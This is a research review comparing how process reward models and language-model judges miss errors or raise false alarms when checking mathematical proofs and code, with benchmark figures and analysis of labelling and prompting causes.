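For a few judges, voting changed the kind of mistake instead. Meta-Llama-3-70B accepted 41.6% of the correct olympiad solutions with one critique and 92.0% with eight, but the share of errors it located fell from 20.9% to 12.0%. One likely reason is that critiques that object can split their votes among different steps, while those that accept all give the same verdict. Suppose eight critiques return "no error" three times, step 2 twice, and steps 1, 4 and 6 once each. Five of the eight object, but "no error" wins because it is the most common verdict. Judges that object nearly every time accepted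 even fewer correct solutions after voting. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate on correct olympiad solutions fell from 5.6% to 1.5%.

Pandit and colleagues asked the open model gpt-oss-20B to label every step "yes" or "no" and took the majority label from 4 to 16 attempts, but voting had little effect. This fits the explanation above, because with only two possible labels, objections to a step can't be split among different answers. Letting the model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9.

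Voting would probably have lowered the false-alarm rate of many of the judges in LSR-Ben, where Sun and colleagues took no votes.

### Olympiad proofs by frontier models

Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions, mostly proofs, that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps, 1,080 of them as correct, so Pandit and colleagues could measure mistakes per step as well as per solution.

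Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the correct steps and caught 10.1% of the wrong ones, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 89.5% and caught 22.1%. Pandit and colleagues found that, from the strongest judge to the weakest, the share of wrong steps caught falls almost to zero while the share of correct steps accepted rises towards 100%. The ranking roughly follows how well the models solve hard problems themselves. In one of their examples, a proof makes a general claim but establishes it for only one input, and the judge Seed-OSS-36B accepts the step.

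Weak judges on ProcessBench often rejected everything, so weak judges do not always make the same mistake. Errors in polished proofs by frontier models may be harder to see than errors in the solutions ProcessBench uses, which came from older, smaller models.

The averages for the 23 judges and six PRMs look very different by step and by solution:

| Average (%) | Judges | PRMs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps accepted | 94 | 79 |
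| Wrong steps caught | 42 | 24 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 90 | 37 |
| Flawed solutions rejected | 57 | 79 |

The PRMs are worse than the judges at both tasks when scored on individual steps. They are also much stricter than the judges on whole solutions, the reverse of LSR-Ben's claim. Much of this strictness comes from false alarms adding up over a solution. The solutions average 9.3 steps, and a verifier that accepts 89.5% of correct steps would accept only about 37% of correct nine-step solutions if its mistakes were independent. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 56%, so its mistakes probably cluster, but it still rejected far more correct solutions than its acceptance rate for individual steps suggests.

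Much of the PRMs' high rejection rate on flawed solutions comes from objections at the wrong step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected 78% of the flawed solutions and identified the first error in 28%. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 96% and identified the first error in 5%. GPT-5, labelling every step, rejected 94% and identified the first error in 68%.

The rates for whole solutions are rough, especially for PRMs. Pandit and colleagues chose each PRM's threshold using 100 of the 200 solutions, and the published percentages for four of the six PRMs are consistent with a set of 18 correct and 82 flawed solutions. If so, the 56% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is 10 out of 18, with a 95% confidence interval from about 34% to 75%. The thresholds were also chosen to maximize a combination of balanced F1 scores, so they may favour strictness for the same reason as in LSR-Ben.

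Results also depended on which model wrote the solution. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three judges to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

### Asking for one step or for all of them

The judges in LSR-Ben had to name the first error. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a label on every step instead, the change affected false alarms far more than it affected the share of errors located:

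| Judge | First error requested: located | First error requested: correct solutions accepted | Every step labelled: located | Every step labelled: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 39.9 | 52.4 | 42.4 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.1 | 42.9 | 5.7 | 90.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 30.4 | 88.1 | 20.3 | 97.6 |

With step labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 rose entirely because it accepted more correct solutions, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell because it located fewer errors. Across the 23 judges, the average acceptance rate for correct solutions rose from 77% to 90%, and only three judges accepted fewer. Asking for "the first incorrect step" may make a model more likely to report one, even when the prompt allows it to answer that there is none.

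Some of the over-identification in LSR-Ben may therefore come from the wording of the prompt. But the prompt doesn't explain the whole difference between judges and PRMs, because even when asked for the first error, the judges in Hard2Verify accepted twice as many correct solutions as the PRMs did.

### Inserted errors

The clearest support for the claim from LSR-Ben comes from Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular kinds of error. The 6,216 resulting cases average 13.4 steps, about two of them wrong. The table gives accuracy on correct and on wrong steps for the six verifiers whose bias they examined:

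| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **PRMs** | | |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1 | 48.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0 | 13.0 |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1 | 79.7 |
| **Judges** | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0 | 49.8 |

Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs tend to favour the verdict "correct", and that the proprietary judges do too, but less strongly. As expected, GPT-4o catches far more wrong steps than ReasonEval-7B and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, but also wrongly flags more than three times as many correct ones. ReasonEval-34B does not fit this pattern, because it catches about as many wrong steps as Gemini and raises almost twice as many false alarms.

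The figures that would make Skywork-7B an exception are doubtful. Its overall score is 36.2 in this comparison but 65.1 in the benchmark's main results. It also scored 93.2 out of 100 on a group of solutions with no wrong steps, which is hard to reconcile with accepting only 30.1% of correct steps.

PRMBench's definition of an error probably also raises the miss rates. It counts redundant steps as wrong even if they are true. A verifier that accepts a true but redundant step has therefore missed an error on PRMBench, but would be correct on ProcessBench.

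Even ReasonEval-7B, which accepts 95.5% of correct steps, would reject about 45% of correct 13-step solutions if its mistakes were independent. This helps reconcile the PRMBench results with the high false-alarm rates on whole solutions in LSR-Ben and Hard2Verify.

### Long reasoning with many errors

Reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer, trying and abandoning ideas along the way. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 such texts in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The texts average 16 sections, and the verifier must find every wrong section, not just the first.

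He and colleagues report the share of wrong sections that each verifier caught (recall) and the share of its objections that were right (precision). They do not report accuracy on correct sections, so their results show misses directly but show false alarms only as a share of all objections.

GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, caught 57.2% of the wrong sections, and 37.4% of its objections were right. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught only 30.3%, and 35.0% of its objections were right. The PRM therefore missed far more errors, but its share of false alarms, nearly two thirds of its objections, was similar to the judge's. The other judges caught between 12.8% and 49.9% of the wrong sections, and the two best PRMs fall within that range. The reasoning model o1-mini, which was strong on ProcessBench, caught 22.9%.

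The PRMs' results depend heavily on how the threshold is set. He and colleagues flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below a PRM's average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, this rule would flag about 16% of the sections, however many were wrong. Under this rule, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM caught 2.5% of the wrong sections, although the same PRM had rejected most of the correct olympiad solutions in ProcessBench. Yet in 31.6% of the texts, the section it scored lowest was wrong, so its scores contained some information that the threshold discarded.

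The judges' scores were clearly lower on texts of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on texts of 1,000 to 3,000, while the PRMs' scores stayed fairly steady. He and colleagues attribute this steadiness to PRMs processing the sections one after another. PRMs' scores may therefore fall less than judges' scores on very long solutions, though the PRMs still did worse on average.

### What predicts a verifier's mistakes

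Across the 25 verifiers in ProcessBench, whether a verifier is a judge or a PRM accounts for about 5% of the variance in how many correct olympiad solutions it accepts, and 12% of the variance in how many errors it locates. In Hard2Verify, this distinction accounts for over three quarters of the variance in how many correct solutions a verifier accepts when the judges label every step, and about half when they name only the first error. But there the PRMs raise more false alarms than the judges. So there is some reason to expect a PRM to miss more errors than a judge, but no reason to expect it to raise fewer false alarms on whole solutions.

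Model strength and problem difficulty are better predictors of missed errors. In ProcessBench, the share of errors located in olympiad problems ranges from 2% to 80% even among judges, and in Hard2Verify, the share of wrong steps caught ranges from 10% to 79%. The six PRMs in ProcessBench locate an average of 43% of errors on GSM8K but 17% on OlympiadBench.

False alarms depend more on how people use the verifier. Changing the prompt shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate for correct solutions by 29 points, and voting shifted Meta-Llama-3-70B's by 50. For PRMs, the threshold and the length of the solution have a similar effect. Individual models still differ widely under the same procedure, as did the judges of physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues tested.

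There is less evidence on subject matter, because only DeltaBench covers several fields, and it reports a combined score for each. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on mathematics, scored 29.6 on mathematics, 31.1 on science, 34.2 on general reasoning and 23.8 on programming. These scores make it less likely that unfamiliar subjects alone explain why PRMs miss so many errors. They do not show that training in one subject carries over to others, because the mathematics problems may have been harder.

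## Why process reward models miss errors

PRMs miss many errors even in mathematics, so some of the causes probably lie in how developers build them. Developers split solutions into steps, label the steps, train a classifier on the labels and choose a threshold. Any of these stages can cause misses, but the evidence about labelling is much better than that about the other stages.

### Splitting solutions into steps

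Developers commonly split a solution into steps at double line breaks. Zheng and colleagues found that models use these breaks inconsistently. Some solutions have a break after every fragment, while others run several inferences together in one paragraph. A PRM gives one score per step, so a small slip in a long paragraph of sound algebra may not lower the score enough to flag the error. Zheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues each had a language model redo the breaks for their benchmarks, so a PRM trained on the original breaks is tested on steps that are divided differently.

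Uneven steps plausibly cause misses, but the little evidence available suggests a small effect. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had four PRMs choose among ten solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They split the solutions into steps in two ways, at double line breaks and at words that signal second thoughts, and no PRM's result differed by more than one problem. But the test measured how often a PRM picked a right answer, which it can do without finding any particular error.

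### Monte Carlo labels

Human labels are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo labels instead. A language model writes several continuations from each step, and the step's label depends on how many of them reach the known right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team sampled eight continuations per step. Their "hard" label is "correct" if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and their "soft" label is the fraction that do.

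In the pens problem, step 3 wrongly says that Anna pays 29.80 dollars. Suppose the completing model continues from there eight times. Six continuations keep the wrong figure and give her 20.20 dollars in change. In the other two, the model redoes the subtraction, gets 28.80 and reaches the right answer, 21.20. The soft label for step 3 is 2/8, or 0.25, and the hard label is "correct". The PRM will therefore train on this wrong step as an example of good reasoning. If all eight continuations from step 4 fail, step 4 gets the label "wrong", so the training data mark the first error one step late.

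Such labels are common whenever a mistake is easy to repair. Let *r* be the chance that a single continuation reaches the right answer. With *N* continuations, the chance that the step gets the hard label "correct" is

P = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

This formula appears in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a paper on PRMs that read images as well as text. For *r* = 0.25, the chance of a wrong label is 90% with 8 continuations and 99% with 16, so a larger sample makes the wrong label more likely. The paper also finds that "correct" labels based on only a few successful continuations are the least reliable.

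Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more continuations to succeed before labeling a step correct, but the average balanced F1 on ProcessBench fell from 40.2, when one success was enough, to 29.5, when all eight continuations had to succeed. This is probably because the models writing the continuations often fail even from correct steps, so a stricter rule mislabels more of those steps as errors.

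### Correct steps and recoverable steps

Monte Carlo labelling measures whether a particular model can still reach the right answer from a step, but whether the step is correct shouldn't depend on which model continues the solution. Yang and colleagues labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions twice, using a different model to complete the solutions each time, and the two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of the steps. Where two labels differ, one must be wrong, so at least one in ten of all the labels was wrong. Agreement was lower on longer solutions.

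Right answers often follow wrong steps, and the harder the problems, the more often this happens. The full ProcessBench figures, as shares of the solutions with a right final answer, are:

| Problem set | Right answer but a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5 |
| MATH | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8 |

These are complete solutions rather than continuations, but they show that a right answer can be weak evidence that the steps before it are correct. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they checked solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model of the kind they also used to write continuations. The share of solutions with correct answers that contained flawed steps ranged from 5.1% on GSM8K to 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

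*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels from four completing models with the human labels in ProcessBench. On problems that a completing model usually solves, the labels tended to place the first error too late, often by only a step or so. Labels that placed it too early occurred mostly on problems that the model rarely solves. A stronger completing model therefore does not remove the noise, because it fails less often after correct steps but also corrects more of the earlier mistakes.

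Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, came closest to isolating the effect of these repairs. Their Monte Carlo labels matched the human labels in PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. They trained one PRM on ordinary Monte Carlo labels. They trained a second on labels that no longer counted a continuation as a success if a language model found that it explicitly corrected the step being labeled. In the pens example, the two successful continuations would no longer count, so step 3 would be labeled "wrong".

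The change roughly doubled the share of errors that the PRM located, from 21.5% to 41.9% on MATH and from 12.6% to 22.5% on OlympiadBench. The share of correct solutions it accepted barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.5% on MATH and from 60.1% to 61.2% on OlympiadBench. If the PRM had merely become stricter, it would have accepted fewer correct solutions. This is the best evidence that Monte Carlo labels cause misses, though the model doing the filtering may have contributed its own judgement about the steps.

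Xie and colleagues then retrained the PRM several times, replacing a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two strongly disagreed. The share of errors located rose again, to 55.2% on MATH and 35.8% on OlympiadBench, while acceptance changed little.

Ding and colleagues corrected for the strength of the completing model by dividing each step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem. If the model always solves the pens problem, step 3 keeps its score of 0.25. On a hard problem that the model solves one time in eight, a sound step with one success in eight scores 1. They applied this correction only to steps close to the labelled error and left out problems that the model rarely solves. Together, these changes raised balanced F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

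### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from different sources. They labelled the same 860,000 training samples once by Monte Carlo and once with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For comparison, they also used Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with Monte Carlo labels, and the human-labelled PRM800K. The table shows how the resulting PRMs did, in per cent:

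| Training labels | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | OlympiadBench: errors located | OlympiadBench: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 46.4 | 95.9 | 7.4 | 93.8 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| Judge, Qwen team's data | 44.0 | 99.0 | 24.7 | 97.1 |
| Human, PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 |

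The Qwen team concluded that Monte Carlo labels are the worst of the three kinds for finding errors. The two PRMs trained on them had average balanced F1 scores of 28.9 and 40.1, compared with 46.5 for the PRM trained on judge labels and 56.5 for the one trained on human labels.

The two PRMs trained on the Qwen team's data are the only ones that differ just in their labels, and comparing them gives better evidence that Monte Carlo labels cause false alarms on hard problems than that they cause misses. Averaged over all four problem sets, both PRMs located about 31% of the errors, but the one with Monte Carlo labels accepted 65% of the correct solutions, while the one with judge labels accepted 97%. The PRM with Monte Carlo labels located more errors on GSM8K and fewer on OlympiadBench. However, it rejected most of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench, so it probably also flagged a step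 before the first real error in many of the flawed ones.

The Math-Shepherd PRM is much closer to the usual description of PRMs. It accepted 94% of the correct olympiad solutions and located 7% of the errors. Its training data differ from the Qwen team's in several ways, so the comparison can't show why one set of Monte Carlo labels produced a lenient PRM and the other a strict one.

Training a process reward model (PRM) on a judge's labels may also cause it to miss errors. As a judge of olympiad solutions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 92.6% of the correct ones but located only 38.7% of the errors. The PRM trained on its labels was even more lenient, probably because the judge had labeled every step whose error it missed as correct.

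Human labels gave the best results with the fewest samples, even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems. But the PRM trained on them still failed to locate nearly two thirds of the olympiad errors, so poor labels cannot be the only cause. (The Qwen team's later PRM of the same size, trained on samples where the Monte Carlo and judge labels agreed, located 55.7%.)

### Tolerance of flawed solutions with right answers

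A PRM that has learned to predict whether the answer will be right might overlook faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. On average over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on PRM800K located 38.2% of these errors, the one trained on judge labels located 26.2%, and the two trained on Monte Carlo labels located 22.2% and 3.8%.

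However, a PRM that finds more errors in general will also find more of these. A fairer test is whether the same PRM does worse when the answer is right than when it is wrong. ProcessBench has 94 flawed MATH solutions with right answers and 500 with wrong ones, so the rate for the second group follows from the published rates by subtraction. The same method works for OlympiadBench, which has 161 and 500. The table shows the share of errors located, in per cent:

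| PRM | MATH: right answer | MATH: wrong answer | OlympiadBench: right answer | OlympiadBench: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd (Monte Carlo labels) | 9.6 | 20.6 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B (Monte Carlo labels) | 18.1 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (human labels) | 50.0 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 37.0 |

The first PRM located errors only about half as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. The gap was much smaller for the other two, although one of them was also trained on Monte Carlo labels. Some PRMs are therefore much worse at finding errors when the answer is right, but Monte Carlo labels do not always cause this problem.

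Zhang and colleagues also recorded which step got the lowest score in the solutions that a PRM ranked best of eight. For four of the eleven PRMs, the lowest-scoring step was the final one in 42% to 55% of these solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so the team concluded that these PRMs had shifted from assessing the reasoning towards assessing the answer. On the first-error task, a PRM that flags only the final step marks an error too late, which counts as a miss in LSR-Ben.

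How often a PRM gives its lowest score to the final step is only loosely related to the type of label it was trained on. The two highest shares, 53% and 55% of solutions, belong to the EurusPRM models, which learn only from labels on whole solutions. The share was 44.5% for the original Math-Shepherd PRM but only 9.8% for the Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data. For the human-labelled PRM, it was 26.8%.

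Another result supports the idea that Monte Carlo PRMs learn to predict whether the final answer will be correct. With the Qwen team's Monte Carlo PRM, choosing the solution with the highest final-step score gave a correct answer 66.7% of the time, compared with 64.1% when solutions were ranked by their lowest step score. With the PRM trained on human labels, the final-step score did worse, at 64.7% compared with 65.6%. The differences are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if only the Monte Carlo PRM's scores estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer.

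### How labels become scores

Let *y* be the label of step *t* (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and *r* the score that the PRM gives it, between 0 and 1. (This *r* is a score, not the success rate used above.) The usual training loss, which Xie and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both use, is cross-entropy:

L = −Σₜ [*y*ₜ log *r*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) log(1 − *r*ₜ)]

Training adjusts the PRM to reduce this loss. Suppose the PRM cannot distinguish the steps within some group, and a share *q* of them have the label "correct". It must give them all the same score *r*, so the average loss is −*q* log *r* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *r*), which is smallest when *r* = *q*. If arithmetic slips like the one in step 3 get the label "correct" 90% of the time, a PRM that fits its training data well will score them at about 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would accept them. Catching them would require a threshold above 0.9,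 which would also reject every correct step that scores below it.

Accurate labels may not prevent this entirely. Zhang and colleagues dropped all steps after the first one labelled wrong, so a flawed solution contributed at most one wrong step. Suppose that half the solutions are flawed, all have eight steps, and the first error is always at step 5. Each pair of one correct and one flawed solution then contributes twelve correct steps and one wrong one, so 92% of the training steps are correct. If the PRM cannot distinguish correct difficult steps from wrong ones, the score that minimizes its loss on them is about 0.92, and it accepts them all.

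This would help explain why even the human-labelled PRM was lenient, but it is only plausible, because none of these studies varied only the balance of correct and wrong steps. LSR-Ben offers weak support. In its first version, the two leading PRMs with tuned thresholds were much stricter than the two Qwen PRMs without tuned thresholds, but the four PRMs also differ in their training.

### When PRMs reject correct work

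The formula for Monte Carlo labels also explains false alarms. Suppose a correct step belongs to a problem so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed. All eight continuations then fail 66% of the time, and the correct step gets the label "wrong". This almost never happens on an easy problem. The Qwen team's Monte Carlo PRM fits this explanation. It accepted 91% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 41% of the correct olympiad ones. Using a judge to label the same data raised the olympiad figure to 97%, so the Monte Carlo labels caused most of those false alarms. Adding more Monte Carlo labels didn't help. With about 3 million samples, the PRM accepted only 28% of the correct olympiad solutions and located 13.2% of the errors, nearly the same share as before.

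Yang and colleagues found that process reward models accepted a smaller share of solutions that made a mistake and later corrected it than of error-free solutions, even though all the self-corrected solutions reached the right answer. Acceptance fell from 98% for error-free solutions to 88% for self-corrected ones with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from 93% to 59% with Skywork-PRM-7B, and from 79% to 27% with the original Math-Shepherd PRM. Rejecting a self-corrected solution is a false alarm if the user only wants a sound final argument, but it would be right on the first-error task, because the solution does contain an error.

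Different PRMs can also err in opposite directions on the same solutions. Yang and colleagues tested PRMs on individual steps from long solutions that often include self-correction. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 97% of the correct steps, but over a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. The original Math-Shepherd PRM accepted only 38% of the correct steps, and 14% of the steps it accepted were wrong. When Yang and colleagues trained their own PRM on the public Math-Shepherd data, it accepted 99% of the correct steps, so the training set alone does not determine how strict a PRM will be.

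### No written reasoning before the score

Checking a step can require trying a value in a formula or looking for a counterexample. An ordinary PRM has to do this in a single pass, without generating any text. This could plausibly cause it to miss errors, but the evidence is indirect.

Sun and colleagues tested judges with thinking mode on and off. On ProcessBench, thinking raised the balanced F1 of Qwen3-8B from 59.3 to 75.7, but that of DeepSeek-V3.2 only from 79.8 to 81.0. The judges write a critique even with thinking off, so the comparison isolates the effect of longer reasoning. It does not show what a PRM would gain, or whether the judges improved because they missed fewer errors.

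Some results also suggest that the lack of written reasoning is not a main cause of missed errors. In the comparison that used one base model in both roles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct located far more errors as a PRM than as a judge writing critiques. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located 55.7% of the errors without written reasoning, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a judge ten times its size, located 38.7%. Good training can evidently make up for much of the missing reasoning, although the reasoning model o1-mini still did much better, at 80.2%. A direct test would train the same model on the same labels with and without written reasoning, which is possible with PRMs that write before they score.

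### Training only on mathematics

The leading PRMs in LSR-Ben miss knowledge errors more often than any other kind (67.2% of them in the revised results). Training only on mathematics could be part of the reason, but it doesn't seem to be the main one, because PRMs with wider training didn't miss fewer. VersaPRM, whose training went beyond mathematics, missed 69.6% of knowledge errors, and Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL, which learned from planning problems, missed 72.5%. Universal-PRM-7B, trained only on mathematics, missed 54.1%, though it also flagged steps too early more often than the other two. Size didn't help either, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM also missed 72.5%.

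Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL missed 58.5% of all errors, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a mathematical PRM of the same size, missed 69.0%. But Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL also flagged errors too early more often (20.4% compared with 12.9%), so it located only 3 percentage points more of them. These PRMs differ in their labels and data as well as their subjects, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of training on mathematics. That training probably contributes to the misses in LSR-Ben, but nobody has shown how much.

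### Separating errors from progress

PRMs often use one score for both whether a step contains an error and whether it helps to reach the solution. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces PathFinder-PRM, a model that separates the two. In a first pass over each step, it predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a miscalculation, and whether it conflicts with the problem or with earlier steps. In a second pass, it uses those two predictions to score whether the step is both correct and a good way forward.

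About 345,000 of the 400,000 training solutions came from PRM800K, whose annotators labeled each step as correct and useful, correct but unhelpful, or wrong. Pala and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors in the wrong steps. The other solutions had Monte Carlo labels, and the team kept only the steps where a language model's judgment matched the label.

PathFinder-PRM reached an average balanced F1 of 69.5 on ProcessBench. A version trained on the same solutions to predict only a single correctness score reached 67.6, so separating error types added about 2 points. When Pala and colleagues used only the solutions from PRM800K, the gain was just 0.3 points (65.2 compared with 64.9). Even the version without separation scored far higher than an earlier PRM trained on PRM800K from the same base model, which reached 56.5. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something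 else in the data or training.

On PRMBench, where GPT-4o inserted the errors, separation raised the overall score from 64.9 to 67.7. The gain was largest for unsound steps, from 65.7 to 70.8, while the score for redundant and circular steps fell from 62.1 to 58.9. The drop makes sense because the model first looks for mistakes and contradictions, and a redundant step may contain neither. These are all combined scores, so they don't show whether PathFinder-PRM misses fewer errors, raises fewer false alarms, or both.

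### Labels beyond the first error

Most PRMs learn nothing from the steps after the first error, so they are poorly prepared for long solutions in which models make mistakes and recover from them. Yang and colleagues labelled these later steps as well. They marked a step wrong if it built on an earlier mistake ("error propagation") and correct if it fixed the mistake or started a sound new approach ("error cessation"). Under these rules, step 4 of the pens solution is wrong, but it would have been correct if it had redone the subtraction and used 28.80.

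Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model apply the rules and trained a PRM on 1.7 million samples. On their test of individual steps, it accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 15% of the steps it accepted were wrong. That is a much better balance than any of the other five PRMs achieved. But the new PRM also had the advantage of training on long solutions like those in the test. And OpenAI's o1 model both labelled training steps and helped to label the test, so the PRM may have gained something from sharing o1's opinions. (When people checked o1's step labels, they approved 96% of them.)

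A narrower experiment kept the same training solutions but removed every step after the first error. With all the labels, the PRM picked a right answer from eight attempts on 78.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Without the later steps, it did so on 76.4%. Adding more solutions to replace the lost labels raised this to 77.0%, and with 64 attempts to choose from, this version and the full one tied at 79.2%. On AIME 2024, with 64 attempts, the full version got seven problems right, and the other two got six and five. Labelling beyond the first error therefore gets more training out of each solution, but this experiment measured only how well the PRM chose answers, so it does not show that the extra labels reduce misses.

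## Why language-model judges reject correct steps and accept wrong ones

Many of a PRM's mistakes come from its training labels. A judge isn't trained on step labels, so its mistakes arise as it interprets its instructions, follows the solution, decides what counts as an error and reaches a verdict. Researchers have tested the instructions most thoroughly, because they can change the prompt while keeping the model and the solutions the same.

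### Three prompts for the same proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tests six models as judges of olympiad proofs that other language models had written and human experts had graded. Two of the judges were frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were open models from the gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 families, with 20 to 122 billion parameters. The proofs came from the datasets IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. The judges had no reference solution and gave a verdict on each whole proof without having to name the faulty step.

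Each model used three prompts. The one from IMO-GradingBench leaves the judge largely free to decide how to grade, and the one from ProofBench provides a marking rubric. The GIMO prompt, from ProofArena, requires a strict check of each step.

GIMO brought misses close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so the sum of those shares fell by 54.6 points. Unless GPT-5.2 also missed more errors under the strict prompt, its false-alarm rate must have risen by at least 54.6 points.

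Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking one step at a time may overlook how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem. They did not test this, and other results make it unlikely that the step-by-step format causes false alarms by itself. Two of the physics judges tested by Yeadon and colleagues raised slightly fewer false alarms when shown one step at a time, and most judges in Hard2Verify became more accepting when they had to label every step. The strict standard in GIMO may matter more than the order of checking.

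A prompt can also change how strict a judge is while leaving its accuracy almost the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten reasoning models whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were right. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points but hardly changed accuracy. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. However, the judges were given the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time. An average judge therefore made only about 21 errors, so a few different verdicts could change these percentages a lot.

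### Asking for an explanation and a repair

A cleaner comparison comes from judges of computer code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took programming tasks that each had a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five judges whether each program met the requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer one also asked for a reason, and the longest asked for a reason and a corrected program. The table shows error rates, in per cent, on HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems:

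| Judge | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: with reason | False alarms: with reason and fix | Misses: verdict only | Misses: with reason | Misses: with reason and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
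| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |

All five judges were stricter with the longest prompt than with the shortest. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs, down from 4, but it rejected 120 correct ones, up from 43. Asking for a reason without a fix had mixed effects. Gemini and Mistral raised slightly fewer false alarms, but Mistral accepted twice as many buggy programs.

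The request for an explanation probably led GPT-4o to find more faults. Writing the explanation could not have made it examine the code more carefully before answering, because the prompts put the verdict first. The longest prompt asks for more writing only after a "no", which may make the model more likely to answer "no". Jin and Chen did not test this, which would require a prompt that asks for just as much writing after a "yes".

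The order may also be why some explanations contradict the verdict. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected a program and then gave reasons why the program was right. Gemini 2.0 Flash's contradictions mostly came from accepting programs and then describing defects in them.

### Prompts that imply an error

A request for the first wrong step may work as a similar hint, as the results from Hard2Verify suggested. Models tend to go along with what a question takes for granted. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), reasoning models left between 37% and 70% of false claims unchallenged when the question strongly presupposed them. A judge that likewise accepted that some step was wrong would keep looking until it found something to object to. This evidence is indirect, since those models were answering factual questions and not checking solutions.

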